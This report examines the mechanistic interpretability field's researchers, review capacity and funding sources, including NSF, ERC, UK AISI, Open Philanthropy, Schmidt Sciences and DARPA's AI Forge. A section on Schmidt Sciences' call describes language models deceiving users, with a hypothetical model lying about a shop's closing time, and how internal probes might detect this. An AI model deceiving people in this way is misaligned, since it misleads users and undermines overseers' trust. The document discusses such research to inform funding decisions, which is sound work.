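Researchers also meet regionally, and New England has a dense cluster of university groups for one region. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop began in 2024 with talks by Max Tegmark of MIT and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, according to its schedule, and met again at Northeastern University in August 2025.

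Mechanistic interpretability is small by the standards of machine learning. The main ICML conference received 23,918 submissions in 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), about thirty times as many as the workshop. But DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) needed only eleven developer teams, and a field that produces hundreds of workshop papers can probably produce eleven credible bids. It is harder to establish who the authors are, because submission counts don't distinguish professors who run laboratories from students who spend a weekend on a paper with a coding agent.

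### Two communities under one name

Many of the field's senior academics come from a community that was studying language models before anyone used the term "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe write in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that by 2016, language-processing researchers were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular at their conferences.

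The other community started with images. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant method in computer vision. He and other researchers at OpenAI first used the term publicly in a series of posts that began in March 2020. Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the goals and methods of this work largely continued what language-processing researchers were already doing.

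Few people on either side noticed. Newcomers to the second community often came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, so an academic who followed only journals and conferences could easily have missed the whole movement. Some of them argued against publishing at all, because it might speed up dangerous capabilities.

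When the second community began publishing at conferences, language-processing researchers complained that it was reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Credit for activation patching was also misplaced. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, credited the method to a paper from that year, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classed activation patching as mechanistic but the credited paper as not mechanistic.

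This affected the quality of the science. In 2018 and 2019, language-processing researchers found that, without a proper experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they learned to run a control. Several years later, the same problem turned up with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on random networks. A reviewer who knew the probing literature would probably have asked for that control from the start.

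The two groups have since moved closer together. Meetings on mechanistic interpretability often invite speakers from the older community, and many language-processing researchers now use the label for their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest, half-jokingly, that money and students are part of the reason. Funders should therefore read the submission counts cautiously, because the number of people who call their work mechanistic can grow faster than the number who have learned to do it.

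The differences still matter on a grant panel. Suppose an applicant proposes a new way to find the features behind a model's grammar. A reviewer from natural language processing may think it unoriginal because she remembers similar work from 2019. A reviewer who came to the field through AI safety may think it out of date because it ignores Anthropic's latest posts. Both could be right about the part of the literature they know. The simplest precaution, which costs the agency nothing, is to appoint one reviewer from each side and ask both to name the closest earlier work.

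### From a summer program to a professorship

Many people now enter the field through a short mentorship program. The best known is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which Saphra and Wiegreffe call a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, supported MATS, and other charities linked to effective altruism have granted millions of dollars for interpretability research. Free online training materials include a curriculum called ARENA, which teaches the standard experimental methods.

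In MATS's summer 2024 cohort, participants did research in Berkeley for ten weeks. A mentor suggests or approves a problem, and a good project may become a workshop paper. The mentor is often from a company. For example, MATS's page on its interpretability stream, *AI Interpretability*, lists Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. This gives newcomers access to some of the most experienced people in the field, and lets them learn its methods and publish in it without working at a university.

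The next step for an academic is a PhD, which typically takes four to six years, usually followed by a postdoctoral post of two or three. Public money is most useful at these two stages, because investigator grants pay for PhD students and postdocs. Belinkov, for example, completed a doctoral thesis at MIT in 2018 on what speech and translation models represent internally, helped to found BlackboxNLP the same year, and was a professor at the Technion in Israel by 2024.

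At any of these points a researcher can leave for a company or a non-profit. One member of the 2024 MATS cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. A company can also let researchers look inside its best models, which a university can't match with any salary.

There seems to be no public count of the professors who lead interpretability groups, or of the researchers who leave universities for companies each year. This is a serious gap for anyone planning a program, and author lists are a crude substitute. The open-problems paper by Sharkey and colleagues, from January 2025, has at least seven authors at universities, including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern, at least five at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and six at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, 18 of whom list a university. The two lists do not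 show a trend towards universities, because people tend to write with those they know, and the first paper's lead authors worked at Apollo while the second's worked at Oxford.

The academics who appear in such lists are also concentrated at a few universities. All seven organisers of BlackboxNLP 2025 were at universities, but two were at the Technion and two at Boston University. Saphra had joined Boston University by the time of the 2026 survey. Agencies normally bar people from reviewing proposals from their own university, so when three specialists work at the same university, a proposal from any of them rules out the other two as reviewers.

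Some researchers hold positions at both a university and an outside organisation. The 2026 survey lists three such authors, including one at both MIT and Anthropic. These appointments may keep people in teaching who would otherwise leave, and they give students a connection to work on the largest models. They also make it harder to tell whether a grant would add to academic research or subsidise work that a company would have paid for anyway. An agency can deal with this by asking what share of the applicant's time the company pays for and who will own the results.

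### Work outside peer review

Funding panels usually judge applicants by their publications, but much important interpretability work has not been formally peer reviewed. In their survey, Barez and colleagues mark citations to peer-reviewed papers and books in one colour and everything else, including preprints, technical reports, blog posts and workshop papers, in another. They give no overall total, so the colours are more useful for judging individual claims than for measuring how much of the field's work is peer reviewed. They warn against treating work without peer review as worse by default, because some of it went through substantial internal review at leading organisations.

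Under that survey's rule, all 801 submissions to the 2026 workshop were outside formal peer review when they arrived, except those a conference had already accepted. The workshop reviews papers but does not publish proceedings, and authors can still submit the same work elsewhere.

Research on SAEs mixes the two kinds of publication. Anthropic announced its SAE results in a company post in 2023, and a group of mostly independent researchers presented a similar method in 2024 at ICLR, a leading peer-reviewed conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the company post with setting off a burst of follow-up work, including a social media message announcing SAEs for every layer of Llama 3 8B. Researchers could download and use these SAEs immediately, which many journal articles don't allow with their results. But a panel member from another field would not know how to weigh such a release in a grant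 application.

Criticism is even more scattered than the results. Lan and colleagues note that useful corrections sit in forum comments, chat servers and private messages, where people can delete them or never find them again. A reviewer who reads only the published paper may therefore recommend funding a method whose faults specialists have already discussed at length. Lan and colleagues propose guidelines partly for such reviewers. Until guidelines exist, an agency could ask applicants to list the known objections to their method and link to the discussions. Specialists on the panel could check whether applicants have listed the objections honestly.

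Some of this is changing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* announced the first workshop, held at ICML, and called it "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". BlackboxNLP added a special track on reproducibility and reliability for its 2026 edition in Budapest, including a challenge with its own deadline. A student who spends six months repeating someone else's experiment can now publish a paper on it, which she needs for an academic job.

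### Who could review a large call

If each of the 742 papers that passed the workshop's first screening in 2026 needs three reviews, that makes 2,226 reviews, or about 560 people writing four each. In August 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited anyone who had written a paper in the field to volunteer as a reviewer.

The quality of the reviews appears to be suffering. An automatic detector classed almost all of the workshop's 2024 reviews as human-written, but in 2026 it flagged at least part of the text as AI-written in half of the reviews, and all of it in 17%. Twenty-four heavily AI-written papers received both human-written and AI-written reviews, and the AI-written reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, and the detector recognises a style of writing, so it can't show whether a person read the paper before asking a model to polish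 the review. Still, reviews that favour AI-written papers are not much help in sorting 801 papers. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) argues that AI agents can already run experiments in this field, and that the bottleneck is now reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it.

A grant competition needs far fewer reviewers than a workshop, but they have to be more senior and more independent. Suppose 50 academics have enough experience to judge a proposal, and an agency receives 20 proposals, each with two of these academics on its team. That leaves ten to review. If each of the ten has recently written papers with members of five teams, each can still review the other 15 proposals. At three reviews per proposal, the agency needs 60 reviews, or six from each person, which is manageable. But the best-connected team, which is quite likely to be the strongest applicant,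 may have worked with eight of the ten, leaving only two of the three reviewers its proposal needs.

The figure of 50 is invented, but the overlap is real. At least six of BlackboxNLP's 53 reviewers in 2025 also had papers in the same proceedings. That is normal at a workshop, and nobody reviews their own paper. The people involved in that year's competition on finding circuits were more closely connected. Dana Arad and Belinkov helped to organise it and also co-wrote one of the three entries in the proceedings. Aaron Mueller, who led the benchmark, was another organiser. Automatic scoring on private data leaves little room for favouritism, so the result is probably sound, but a public agency could not award funding with organisers among the applicants.

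Researchers at companies could fill some of the gaps on review panels, and they often know the methods best. However, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have an interest in which methods the public pays to develop, and their staff may have trained or hired the applicants' students. Neighbouring fields are a better source of reviewers. A statistician can tell whether a result would hold on a new sample of sentences, and a neuroscientist who studies brain lesions knows how a backup system can hide the effect of damage. These reviewers don't need to have trained an SAE themselves, as long as someone else on the panel has.

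### Is the supply too shallow?

On this evidence, sceptics of a large public program can reasonably argue that a sudden increase in funding would mostly raise salaries or go to people who have relabelled their old projects. The submission counts are inflated, many skilled people work at companies, and the remaining professors can supervise only so many students. Even if the money attracted good newcomers, a student who started a PhD in autumn 2027 would finish between about 2031 and 2033, too late to help with a four-year program that began the same year.

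The usual reply is that grants create the supply of researchers, because students go where places are funded and universities hire in subjects that bring in grants. The field's growth offers some support for this, since it went from private chat servers to 801 workshop submissions within about three years while charities were paying for training and research. But public interest in AI also surged over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the growth the grants caused.

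New funding would add students more easily than supervisors. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech professor, who observed in 2024 that researchers who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A laboratory with a grant should therefore have little trouble finding applicants. Finding more supervisors is much harder, because universities create permanent posts when they expect to need them for decades, and a single three-year grant doesn't give them that expectation.

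The quickest way to get more supervisors is to recruit professors from nearby subjects, as DARPA did for XAI. Interpretability has already gained some supervisors from the merger of the two communities, which brought in language-processing professors who had been training students in related methods for years. More people can therefore lead projects than one would expect in a field with such a new name, though many of them will need a collaborator who knows the newer methods.

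The workforce looks adequate for investigator grants now, and probably for a mission program of about ten teams, if the agency lets the teams mix specialists with outsiders and chooses its examiners before the call opens, while the best candidates are still free of conflicts. The case for a shared facility is harder to judge because it depends on how many separate university groups would use it, and 801 submissions could come from 400 groups or from 100. The workshop's organisers could settle much of this by publishing how many universities the senior authors come from for each edition.

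The length of the awards may matter as much as their size. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that the AI safety community could turn away from mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of its generous funding. When a three-year grant ended, a student could then be halfway through a PhD with no obvious way to fund the rest. An agency that wants to build a workforce should make at least some awards long enough to cover a whole doctorate.

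## Which public bodies already fund the field, and on what terms?

Some public awards to interpretability researchers already last long enough to cover a doctorate. In 2026, NSF gave Ziyu Yao, an assistant professor of computer science at George Mason University, $674,100 over five years through CAREER, its program for early-career faculty. The university's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood* identifies her subject as mechanistic interpretability. She won the award under NSF's ordinary review criteria, so the field did not need its own program to receive funding.

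### Two single grants

Yao studies language models that write computer code. Her team will investigate how a model applies the syntax of a programming language, recalls what pieces of code mean and reasons while it writes. They will also study how training data and training methods shape these mechanisms, and try to use the findings to improve coding models. Yao says many older methods don't work efficiently on today's large models. Researchers also often have to design each experiment by hand, so she plans a framework in which AI does much of that work.

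CAREER awards come with a plan for broader impact. Yao's includes outreach on AI literacy, new courses, free teaching materials and research places for undergraduates. The award is small for so much work. If overheads take a third, as is common at US universities, about $90,000 a year remains, enough for roughly one doctoral student, some of Yao's time and a little computing.

George Mason University mentions no target the project has to hit, which is normal for an investigator grant. Yao does pose a testable question: "Can interpretability actually help us build better AI systems?" Code is a good place to answer it because a program either passes its tests or fails. Her team could pick a mistake a coding model often makes, correct it using the mechanism they found, and compare the result with ordinary retraining at the same cost. An outsider could check the scores without judging the explanation.

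NSF had already funded Yao for such work. *Moran and Yao to study interpretability for neural language models* (2023) announced NSF funding for her and fellow computer scientist Kevin Moran. They planned a framework to help the people who build and use AI coding tools understand why the underlying models make their predictions.

In Europe, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion won a European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grant in the 2024 round. The project's entry in the EU's CORDIS research database, *Interpreting and controlling large language models*, lists four objectives. Belinkov will study how language models store and recall information, and develop ways to update and repair it. He will look for the mechanisms behind reasoning and simulation, and repair problems caused by alignment training. He will examine how training produces a model's mechanisms and how to control that process more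 finely. He will also establish a standard benchmark for mechanistic interpretability.

The round's 494 grants totalled €780 million, an average of about €1.6 million, and 11% of proposals succeeded (Technion, 2024). If Belinkov's award is near the average, it is more than twice the size of Yao's.

The ERC's database entry gives no threshold for success either, and the benchmark is the only promised result that is easy to check. Belinkov's group has already helped to build one, MIB, with Mueller and colleagues. In July 2025 Tal Haklay, one of his doctoral students, announced a poster on it at the ICML conference. MIB is very close to what Belinkov promised, though it is unclear whether ERC money paid for any of it. Use by other groups is a stricter test, since the stated purpose is to bring scattered efforts together. Adoption started slowly, with only three teams submitting circuits to the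 2025 competition.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of NSF awards to the field by year, and searching award titles would not produce one. A search for "mechanistic" would miss the 2023 award to Moran and Yao. Searching for "interpretable" would return *CAREER: Toward Interpretable AI*, a $597,729 NSF award for systems that explain their decisions to people intuitively, which belongs to the older tradition of Explainable AI. The largest known NSF award in this area pays for a shared facility, and its public abstract contains neither word.

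### Experiments on a model hosted elsewhere

That facility is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build it under David Bau, a computer science professor there. NDIF is meant to let researchers across the United States look inside large open models they could not run themselves.

A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at the usual two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so just loading it requires at least three processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Arjun Guha, another of the project's leaders, says in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* that this puts large models beyond the budget of most laboratories. He adds that scientific experiments need to run models in ways that commercial services do not support. For efficiency,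 those services return the answer without the intermediate computations. Bau compares NDIF to an MRI machine that can read every neuron at every moment.

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the experiment on Mary and John in a model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. She uses the project's open-source library to write a short program that specifies the two sentences, the head whose activation she wants to copy from one run into the other, and the scores she wants back. She tests the program with a small model on her own computer, then sends it to the facility. The large model is already loaded there, so she doesn't have to download it. The facility runs the model on both sentences, copies the activation and returns the scores for "Mary" and "John".

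The large model has 5,120 heads, so testing each one on 1,000 pairs of sentences would take more than five million patched runs. Under the plan in the award abstract, reproduced in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, many scientists would share the same computing capacity at once, so no group would have to buy hardware for one such experiment. Sharing can work because each researcher's changes apply only to her own runs and don't alter the stored model.

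NDIF's basic service lets researchers inspect and modify a model's computations, so it isn't tied to any one method. Researchers can't use it to study ChatGPT or Gemini, because OpenAI and Google have not opened those models to outside research. At the launch, Northeastern University named Mistral AI and Meta as examples of companies whose open models NDIF could offer.

NSF made the award as a cooperative agreement, which involves the agency more closely than an ordinary grant does. It runs from May 2024 through April 2028. NSF committed $1.6 million at the start and had raised this to $6.2 million by August 2025, about 69% of the announced total. Northeastern builds the software, and its partner, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, supplies the hardware through its DeltaAI cluster.

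The award also pays for teaching people to use the facility. The plan includes online modules, course materials and workshops around the country, developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges. This is sensible because nobody knows how many separate university groups work in the field, and training can create some of the users that a facility needs. But the training also makes the usage figures easier to inflate, because a student who runs one exercise during a workshop counts as a user even if she never comes back.

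More than two years after NDIF's award began, there seem to be no public figures on its users or the research it has made possible. NSF will need them before it decides whether to fund the facility beyond 2028. The most useful figures would be how many groups outside Northeastern keep using it month after month, and how many of their results required a model too large for their own machines. If most of the use is for small models that people could have run on their own machines, the facility is a convenience and the case for renewing it is weak.

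These sums are a small part of NSF's AI budget. The agency invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to *Super Intelligence*, its recently renamed page on the subject. NDIF and Yao's award together come to about $2.4 million a year, or a third of 1% of that. The field's actual share is higher because other NSF awards also support it.

### Britain, Canada and France

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, which works out at about £450,000 for each of the first 60 projects. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so at most 7.5% succeeded, a slightly lower rate than for the ERC's latest Starting Grants.

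The selection was much quicker than at a typical research council. UK AISI's *How to apply* gave 10 September as the deadline for first applications and 17 September as the date for results. If the institute kept to this timetable, it assessed more than 800 submissions in a week for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. It then helped the 101 shortlisted teams with their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. About six in ten of those teams won funding. Applicants who know a method well but have never written a large proposal probably benefit from the institute's help, which NSF reviewers do not offer.

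UK AISI's announcement does not divide the total by subject, so the amount that went to interpretability is unknown. The Alignment Project listed interpretability among the areas it wanted to fund, because interpretability tools might detect hidden properties like deception and let researchers change a model's behaviour directly. Of the three projects the announcement describes at length, one designs a new system whose reasoning people can inspect, one applies economic theory, and one develops a more predictable way to train models. None of them studies the internals of an existing model. UK AISI also wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas that AI safety researchers underrate, and they already give interpretability plenty of attention.

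The fund combines public and private money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also belong to the coalition behind it. This brings in money and computing that a government would otherwise have to find. But some of these companies are helping to pay for research on their own models, so UK AISI should say clearly what part, if any, they play in choosing projects.

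Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get cloud computing and advice from UK AISI's researchers. When the institute announced the 60 projects, it said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to run other academic grants.

ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI program, compared with the fund's original £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. But Safeguarded AI aims for mathematical guarantees of how an AI system will behave, so interpretability researchers can't count it as funding for their field.

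Canada joined the Alignment Project with four projects. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). All four draw on other fields, such as game theory and statistics. Yonatan Kahn's project at the University of Toronto is the closest to interpretability. He will generate simulated physics data whose underlying quantities are known, so researchers can check whether a model has learned them. This resembles tests in which researchers train a model to use a circuit they have specified.

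An earlier Canadian round funded more projects with smaller grants. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, lists ten projects that each received C$100,000 for one year. One of them, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. A one-year grant can pay a postdoc to finish work already under way, but it is too short to safely support a new doctoral student.

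French support comes from many small sources, and some of it paid for research that exposed the field's weaknesses. Méloux and colleagues showed how much circuits change when researchers resample the input sentences. They acknowledge partial support from the national research organisation CNRS and an AI institute in Grenoble, and computing time from France's national supercomputing agency. Companies have less reason to pay for checks on methods they use and promote, so this research is a good use of public money.

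CNRS also advertises doctoral posts in mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Language* offers a 36-month contract in a Paris laboratory from November 2026, at €2,300 a month before tax, or €82,800 in total. The student will work on language models inspired by biology and cognition, using electrical recordings from inside the human brain. Lakretz's *CRCNS* describes a related project at the same laboratory, in partnership with New York University, to test models against several kinds of brain data. France's national research agency, ANR, is giving the project €438,723 over four years.

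Other awards are borderline cases. The Pays de la Loire region is funding LIUM's *Interpretable Language Models (InLM)* until June 2027. In 2025, ANR selected LOGIX, a project that uses logic to explain neural networks. A total for French public funding would depend on whether such projects count, and the published amounts are too incomplete to calculate one even without them.

### How Bau's group moved from private to public money

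Bau was the first author of the 2017 paper on network dissection, the method for labelling individual units that one of DARPA's XAI teams later used. The first grants to his group at Northeastern were philanthropic. Open Philanthropy, a large US funder now called Coefficient Giving, first supported his work in April 2022. The later sums come from Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) and its list of related grants.

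| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $562,128 over two years | Research on interpreting large language models |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $116,072 | A postdoctoral post for Sam Marks |
| May 2024 | NSF | $9 million over four years | Building NDIF |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 over two years | Research on interpreting large language models |

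The three philanthropic grants in the table add up to $1.77 million, about a fifth of NSF's award, but they came early. Bau had private support for about two years before the NSF award started, which gave his group time to produce results and learn what kind of facility researchers lacked. The early support probably strengthened his proposal, but nobody knows whether NSF would have rejected it otherwise.

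Private support continued after the public money arrived. Open Philanthropy's research funding for the group almost doubled, from about $281,000 a year under its 2022 grant to $548,000 a year under its 2024 grant. NSF's award pays for software, access to large models and training for researchers across the country, while Open Philanthropy's grants pay for the group's own research and the people who do it.

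Belinkov followed a similar path. Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023) announced that he and Bau had won Open Philanthropy funding together for an "Initiative for the Interpretable Control of AI". They wanted to trace what language models know about the world and find new ways to control unexpected capabilities. About twenty months later, Belinkov had an ERC grant with much the same aims. Because he and Bau shared the earlier grant, their cases amount to little more than one example of private money leading to public money. Researchers can also start with public funding, as Yao already had NSF funding for interpretability in 2023.

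Relying on one donor is risky. In July 2025 the news outlet Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, its main funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, and called it the largest philanthropic funder in this area. A change of priorities at one foundation could therefore affect many laboratories at once, including those whose shared equipment NSF is paying for.

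### A private call with a stricter test

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, invited interpretability proposals by 26 May 2026. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. A one-year project could ask for the full million, more than Yao will receive in five years. Universities can charge at most 10% for overheads, so nearly all the money goes to research.

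The call covers only deception by language models. Applicants have to detect it or steer a model away from it, or show what such tools are good for. Schmidt Sciences calls a model's behaviour deceptive when its words or actions conflict with its own internal representation of the truth or of the best action. Staff and outside reviewers judge each proposal on six criteria:

- how well it fits the research agenda
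- its scientific quality and rigour
- its potential impact
- whether the project is feasible at the proposed size
- the team's expertise and the time it will commit
- whether the budget is reasonable for the goals

Most of this would look familiar to an NSF reviewer. Unusually, though, Schmidt Sciences asks that the tools outperform baselines that have no access to the model's weights (its internal adjustable values). It also asks that steering methods do better than prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. AxBench shows how hard this can be, since simple prompting beat every internal method at steering. Schmidt Sciences also invites negative results that show where ordinary fine-tuning consistently wins. Few funders openly invite such results, and doing so gives researchers a reason to report failures.

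The definition of deception makes it hard to tell whether a probe is right. If a model tells a customer that a shop closes at six, while a probe indicates that the model represents the closing time as five, either the model is deceiving the customer or the probe is wrong. A team can get good independent evidence of what the model knew by first asking a neutral question that the model answers correctly, then putting it in a situation that rewards the wrong answer, such as a sales conversation. This works for plain facts but much less well for subtler kinds of deception on Schmidt Sciences' list, such as omitting relevant information or overstating certainty.

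A team could also satisfy the call without explaining much. Schmidt Sciences describes supervised probing as the best current way to detect deceptive behaviour, and a probe that beats every output-based monitor would be a success even if nobody knew how the model produced the lie. This is reasonable for a funder that wants safer models, but it would not give a funder that wants to know how networks compute what it was looking for.

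The call is a pilot, and Schmidt Sciences says it may invest significantly more if it sees signs of meaningful progress. Grantees write interim and final reports and meet program officers, but the meetings are explicitly not evaluative, so oversight is much lighter than in a mission program that tests grantees' progress. Winners can also get access to the organisation's computing cluster, credits for commercial models and help from professional software engineers. The engineers may be the most valuable of these to a small university group, because ordinary research grants rarely cover one and much of the field's code is hard for other people to run.

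The call excludes research on new training objectives for sparse autoencoders unless it measures the effect on monitoring or steering. It also excludes general-purpose auditing techniques and work on predicting how a model will generalise, unless they address deception. A student studying why two circuits for the same behaviour barely overlap would have to refocus her project on deception or apply to another funder. NSF and the ERC can fund her project as it stands, since neither requires her method to outperform prompting.

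## What does the AI Forge program show about how ready DARPA and NSF think the field is?

In June 2026, NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, which will pay US universities for one-year projects on AI for national security. The program has a much tighter schedule than NSF's ordinary grants. Interpretability is one of its three research areas, along with AI control (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping them working under deliberate attack).

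The White House proposed the program in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a technology program on these three subjects with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. DARPA quotes this item in its guide for researchers, *AI Forge*. Because the White House had already chosen the subject, the program's existence is weak evidence that DARPA or NSF thought interpretability was ready. What the agencies asked for and the terms they offered are better evidence of their view.

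### From the Action Plan to the first call

In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems. DARPA does not list university researchers among the participants, although universities will lead all the projects.

On 1 June DARPA published fifteen research challenges, five in each area, and asked universities to describe their capabilities within three weeks. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program's forum of universities, companies and agencies, then issued the first call for proposals. Granted AI, a commercial listing rather than an agency source, gives the deadline as 24 August.

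Little has happened in public since. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that operates the program's online platform, showed no active projects in late August, which is expected so soon after the deadline. On 8 October the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, announced an agreement with NSF that covers AI Forge. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* describes AI Forge as a $40 million initiative. The full press release, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives the same figure but doesn't specify what period it covers or who would pay.

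In late October, DARPA's program page mentioned no winners and no Pitch Day, when shortlisted teams present their proposals. Neither seems to have been announced elsewhere, so AI Forge has no results to judge yet. The agencies promised to revisit the challenges every six months. The first revision is due around the start of December 2026, and no revised list seems to be public.

### Five challenges, one of them clearly mechanistic

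DARPA defines interpretability as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans. This definition is closer to the aim of its old Explainable AI program (XAI) than to mechanistic interpretability, and the five challenges are similarly broad.

| Challenge | What researchers have to do | Access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causal interpretability | Find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress | Needed |
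| 2. Long-horizon failures | Trace a failure to its cause somewhere in a long series of interactions | Ruled out |
| 3. Automated interpretability | Generate explanations for different kinds of user, and keep checking them | Useful but not essential |
| 4. AI agents | Work out why an agent took a whole sequence of actions | Useful, and essential for part of the work |
| 5. Scientific discovery | Judge AI-produced science that may be beyond human experts | Not needed |

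DARPA settles the question of access only for the first two. The other three entries are inferences from its descriptions.

Most interpretability researchers would recognise the first challenge as their own. DARPA wants operators to be able to predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour, and to debug it when it does something unexpected. Current circuits are poor at this kind of debugging. For example, the one for Mary and John misses most of the model's errors. DARPA also suggests using the same tools on models trained on scientific data, to extract ideas that people have not thought of.

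The second challenge requires a team to find causes without looking inside the model. Suppose an AI agent that manages supplies for a military base orders the wrong fuel at step 40 of a task. An investigator suspects a mistaken note the agent saved to memory at step 3. She restores the system to step 3, corrects the note and lets the agent continue. The agent may act differently each time, so she does this 100 times, and another 100 times with the mistake left in. If the agent orders the wrong fuel in 15 of the corrected runs and 80 of the uncorrected ones, the mistake raised the failure rate by 65 percentage points.

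This method applies the logic of activation patching from outside the model. It gives an operator a causal explanation they can act on, but it doesn't show why the model relied on the note. It also requires a good enough record to restore step 3, which is one reason DARPA wants tools that keep verifiable logs of what an agent did.

The third challenge is to automate explanations, many of which experts now build by hand. DARPA wants systems that produce them from text, images, audio and other sensor data, but it warns that these systems could produce fluent explanations that don't match what the model does. Tools that describe activations in plain words already have this problem.

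The fourth is harder to classify. A team could reconstruct much of an agent's behaviour, including its plans, tool use and memory changes, from its logs. DARPA also wants methods that reconstruct the agent's internal state, which for the underlying model probably means reading activations. Most circuit methods explain the choice of one token, while an agent may produce many thousands during a single task, so DARPA is asking for a large extension of what the field can do.

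The fifth challenge has the weakest connection to mechanistic interpretability. It concerns how people can check an AI system's proofs, experiments and hypotheses when the system has more knowledge than they do. Someone who studies peer review or experimental design might well be better qualified to lead this project than someone who studies circuits.

A university could therefore win an interpretability award from AI Forge without studying a model's internals. Totals of public funding for mechanistic interpretability should not include a share of the $40 million until the list of projects is available.

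### What DARPA writes about the state of the field

DARPA calls the academic work on causal interpretability promising, but says that many current methods only show correlations and that interpretability methods "do not currently scale". It wants to move from "academic proofs-of-concept" to mechanisms that operators can test and rely on.

In other words, DARPA thinks the basic idea works in some cases but that nobody has yet made it dependable. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence on seeds, samples and benchmarks. But calls for proposals stress what is missing because that is what the money is meant to fix. DARPA makes much the same complaint about scaling in its introduction to AI control, so DARPA is not singling out interpretability as unusually immature.

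DARPA's reason for public funding fits interpretability less well. It argues that private industry has underfunded the challenges because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That may be true of tracing an agent's failure on a military network, but it is less true of finding the mechanisms inside language models, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both paid for a great deal of this work. A better argument for the first challenge is that universities can study open models and publish results that outsiders can repeat.

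NSF doesn't separately assess the methods in its announcement, which is almost the same as DARPA's. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, describes the benefit as linking AI companies, university talent and the needs of the intelligence community. This is a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't show whether NSF thinks interpretability is ready for deadlines.

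The clearest sign of caution is that DARPA publishes no common performance targets with the challenges. It sets the subjects and the schedule, as in any mission program, but specifies no required models, baselines or error rates. It treats "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks" as something the research still has to produce. Individual contracts may contain targets that the public can't see.

### The terms

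DARPA calls the projects Project Ventures. Its request to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, and DARPA expected to make several awards a year. For the first cycle, GovSignals gives a lower limit of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads, over twelve months. Applicants estimate their computing needs separately.

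The first cycle's maximum is about eleven times the yearly value of Ziyu Yao's NSF CAREER award, but only a little over twice the award's total value.

| | Yao's CAREER award | AI Forge, first cycle | XAI developer team, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| Money per year | About $135,000 | Up to $1.5 million | $0.8–2 million |
| Total | $674,100 | Up to $1.5 million | $3.2–8 million |
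| Who chooses the question | The researcher | The agencies, from a list of fifteen | DARPA, within two problem areas |

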